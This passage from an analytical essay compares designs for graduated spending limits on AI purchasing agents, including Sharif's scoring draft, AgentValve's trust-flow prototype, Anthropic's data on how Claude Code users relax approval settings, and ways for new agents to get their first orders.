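The basic score gives equal weight to verified code, past success, consistent behaviour, length of service and a lack of anomalies. Each successful payment adds half a point, up to 30 points. An attempt to exceed the limit subtracts two points, and an anomaly, such as a payment more than five times the agent's average, subtracts five. Three payments within an hour that each exceed 85% of the limit count as probing, which subtracts 15 points and blocks the agent. Payments between one developer's own agents add no points, and all of a developer's agents share a daily limit, so launching 100 agents doesn't multiply the money at risk.

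These limits rise much faster than the evidence supports. An agent can earn the full 30-point bonus with 60 successful payments, but its failure rate could still be as high as 5%. At $50,000 a payment, the average loss could then be as high as $2,500 per payment. Under the manufacturer's $3 rule, a $50,000 cap would require about 50,000 successful orders.

The waiting periods slow down what Sharif calls trust farming, in which someone makes many small honest payments to prepare for a large fraudulent one. But they total only 51 days, and Sharif acknowledges that a patient attacker could reach the top level in a little over 60. Sharif argues that operating honestly for that long may cost more than the fraud would earn, but this seems doubtful, because sixty payments of $5 cost $300 and the attacker keeps whatever they bought. The attacker would also have to raise the amounts gradually to avoid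 the anomaly check and get past the stricter audits at the top level, but a single $50,000 payment would cover a lot of preparation.

An agent that does nothing for 90 days loses 30 points from its score, but gets them back when it becomes active again. By then it may have a different model or owner, which would be a good reason to make it earn back at least some of those points.

### A limit that fake identities can't raise

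A cap based on a public score is only as reliable as the score, and fake ratings are cheap. AgentValve avoids a public score by giving each relationship a fixed amount of trust, measured in money. Suppose two honest companies each trust a different seller with up to $10, and a thief controls both sellers. The thief can create thousands of fake sellers that vouch for one another, but every payment from an honest company still has to use part of the $20 the two companies have allowed in total. The thief can steal no more than $20 at any given time.

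A company can also buy from a stranger through a chain of trust. If the manufacturer trusts a packaging supplier with $50, and the supplier trusts a glove seller with $30, the manufacturer can spend up to $30 with the glove seller. The payment reserves an equal amount of trust along the whole chain, so nobody else can use it. If the manufacturer is satisfied, the reserved trust becomes available again, and its direct trust in the seller increases by the amount it spent. If it reports a bad purchase, the reserved trust disappears permanently. If it doesn't respond in time, the trust becomes available again but doesn't grow.

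The developers tested a prototype on a local blockchain, using a network of 1,055 accounts built from six months of Ethereum transactions. Adding as many as 10,000 fake identities didn't increase the possible loss, whereas under a rule that summed good ratings from anyone, the possible loss increased 10,000-fold. Both results follow from how the rules work, so the test mainly shows that the software applies its rule correctly. Paying a seller the buyer already trusts would cost about 4 to 21 cents in transaction fees, which is reasonable for an $84 order but far too much for a one-cent web search.

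The protection also blocks many honest purchases when few companies have dealt with one another. In a sample of 100 purchases on the Ethereum network, 44% were impossible because too little trust connected the buyer and the seller. Even with the loosest settings tested, only half the purchases went through. With the same settings on a much denser simulated network, all purchases went through, so the system might work well in a mature market but would be frustrating in a new one.

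A patient thief can still get around the limit. A seller who honestly completes $5,000 of purchases may earn about $5,000 of trust and then steal that amount. If buyers don't notice the fraud before the deadline, their trust becomes available again and the seller can repeat the theft. But the amount a seller can steal depends on the value of real purchases, so 60 purchases of $5 would earn about $300 of trust, not a $50,000 limit.

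None of these three designs comes with results from real customers. Sharif has published software that implements the scoring, and AgentValve has a tested prototype, but neither shows whether graduated limits reduce losses in ordinary use.

### How users loosen the limits themselves

There is better evidence of how people change an agent's limits when they decide for themselves. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) studied users of Claude Code. New users let the agent work without approving each action in about 20% of sessions, while people who had used it for 750 sessions did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. (A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops.) Anthropic thinks people move from approving every step to watching the work and stepping in when necessary.

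These figures show how much freedom users give the agent, not how reliable it is. The study didn't compare failure rates between sessions with and without approval. Claude Code asks for approval by default, so part of the increase may come from people turning off a setting they find annoying. People who had bad experiences may also have stopped using the agent before reaching 750 sessions.

The number of interruptions doesn't measure how often the agent failed, either. In 32% of cases, users were adding missing technical context or making corrections, and in 17% the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Experienced users may also interrupt more because they give the agent harder tasks.

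Anthropic has somewhat stronger evidence about its own employees. Between August and December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on their most difficult tasks doubled, while average human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. This suggests that Claude's work improved as it got more freedom, although Claude judged which sessions had succeeded.

Watching an agent and interrupting it suits programming, because people can test code before they release it. It is less useful for payments. If the manufacturer's clerk notices a mistaken bank transfer a minute after the agent sends it, interrupting the agent won't bring the money back.

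### Getting the first job

Under the manufacturer's rule, the purchasing agent starts with no record and a cap of $3, which is too low for almost any order. It can't earn a higher cap until someone gives it work. *When AI Agents Compete for Jobs* (2025) predicts that buyers' doubts will slow the adoption of new agents, lower what people will pay for them, and give them fewer chances to learn from real work.

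A supervised trial is the most direct solution. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) compares it to starting a new employee on supervised, limited or reversible duties. The agent proposes orders and a clerk checks them before payment. If each check takes three minutes and the clerk costs $30 an hour, checking 100 orders costs $150. The manufacturer can avoid this expense by choosing an agent that already has a good record, so a newcomer may have to lower its price to get a trial.

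The agent's operator can instead guarantee to cover losses. If the manufacturer can expect to recover a fraction r of each loss, the formula becomes:

cap = tolerated loss per order / (upper bound on p × (1 − r))

If the operator reliably guarantees to cover 90% of losses, the cap can be ten times as high, so a new agent could start at $30 and reach $1,000 after 100 clean orders. On $1,000 orders, the guarantee costs the operator an average of 90 cents an order if the agent fails 0.1% of the time and $27 if it fails 3% of the time, so an operator's willingness to offer it is some evidence that the agent works well. But a guarantee is worth little if the operator might go bankrupt, which gives large companies an advantage.

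A deposit avoids the risk of bankruptcy but ties up cash. AgentValve charges new sellers a nonrefundable fee. A seller who pays $100 starts with $100 of trust, so a thief gains nothing by paying the fee repeatedly under new names. An honest seller with a 10% profit margin has to sell $1,000 of goods to earn back the fee.

Starting with small tasks requires no money up front, but the newcomer earns less. Suppose agents earn 2% of each order. If a new agent's cap rises by $1 an order and every order is as large as the cap allows, its first 100 orders are worth about $5,000 and earn it about $100. An established agent with a $1,000 cap could handle 100 orders averaging $500 and earn $1,000. Starting small isn't always possible. At the lowest level in Sharif's draft, an agent can't spend anything, so it has to earn its first points another way, such as by having its code verified.

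Recommendation systems can add to the advantage of established agents. *Anduin* (2026) rates sellers for each buyer based on purchases by other buyers who use some of the same sellers. This makes fake ratings less useful, but a new seller stays unrated until one of those buyers tries it.

Established agents' advantage doesn't have to be permanent. In a simulation of an agent market, *Holos* (2026) introduced one strong agent and one weak one halfway through. The strong agent soon received more work than the agents already there, and the weak one's standing quickly fell. This shows that a good newcomer can catch up if the market gives it work and measures the results well. But a newcomer that is only slightly better could need thousands of orders to prove it.

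The manufacturer could reserve 5% of its orders for new agents. At ten orders a day, a newcomer would get one order every two days and would need 200 days to complete 100. Its vendor might well update the model before then, but established agents are updated too. If customers lowered an agent's cap whenever its model changed, and raised it as the new version completed orders, they would be safer after a bad update, and newcomers would have less of a lead to overcome.
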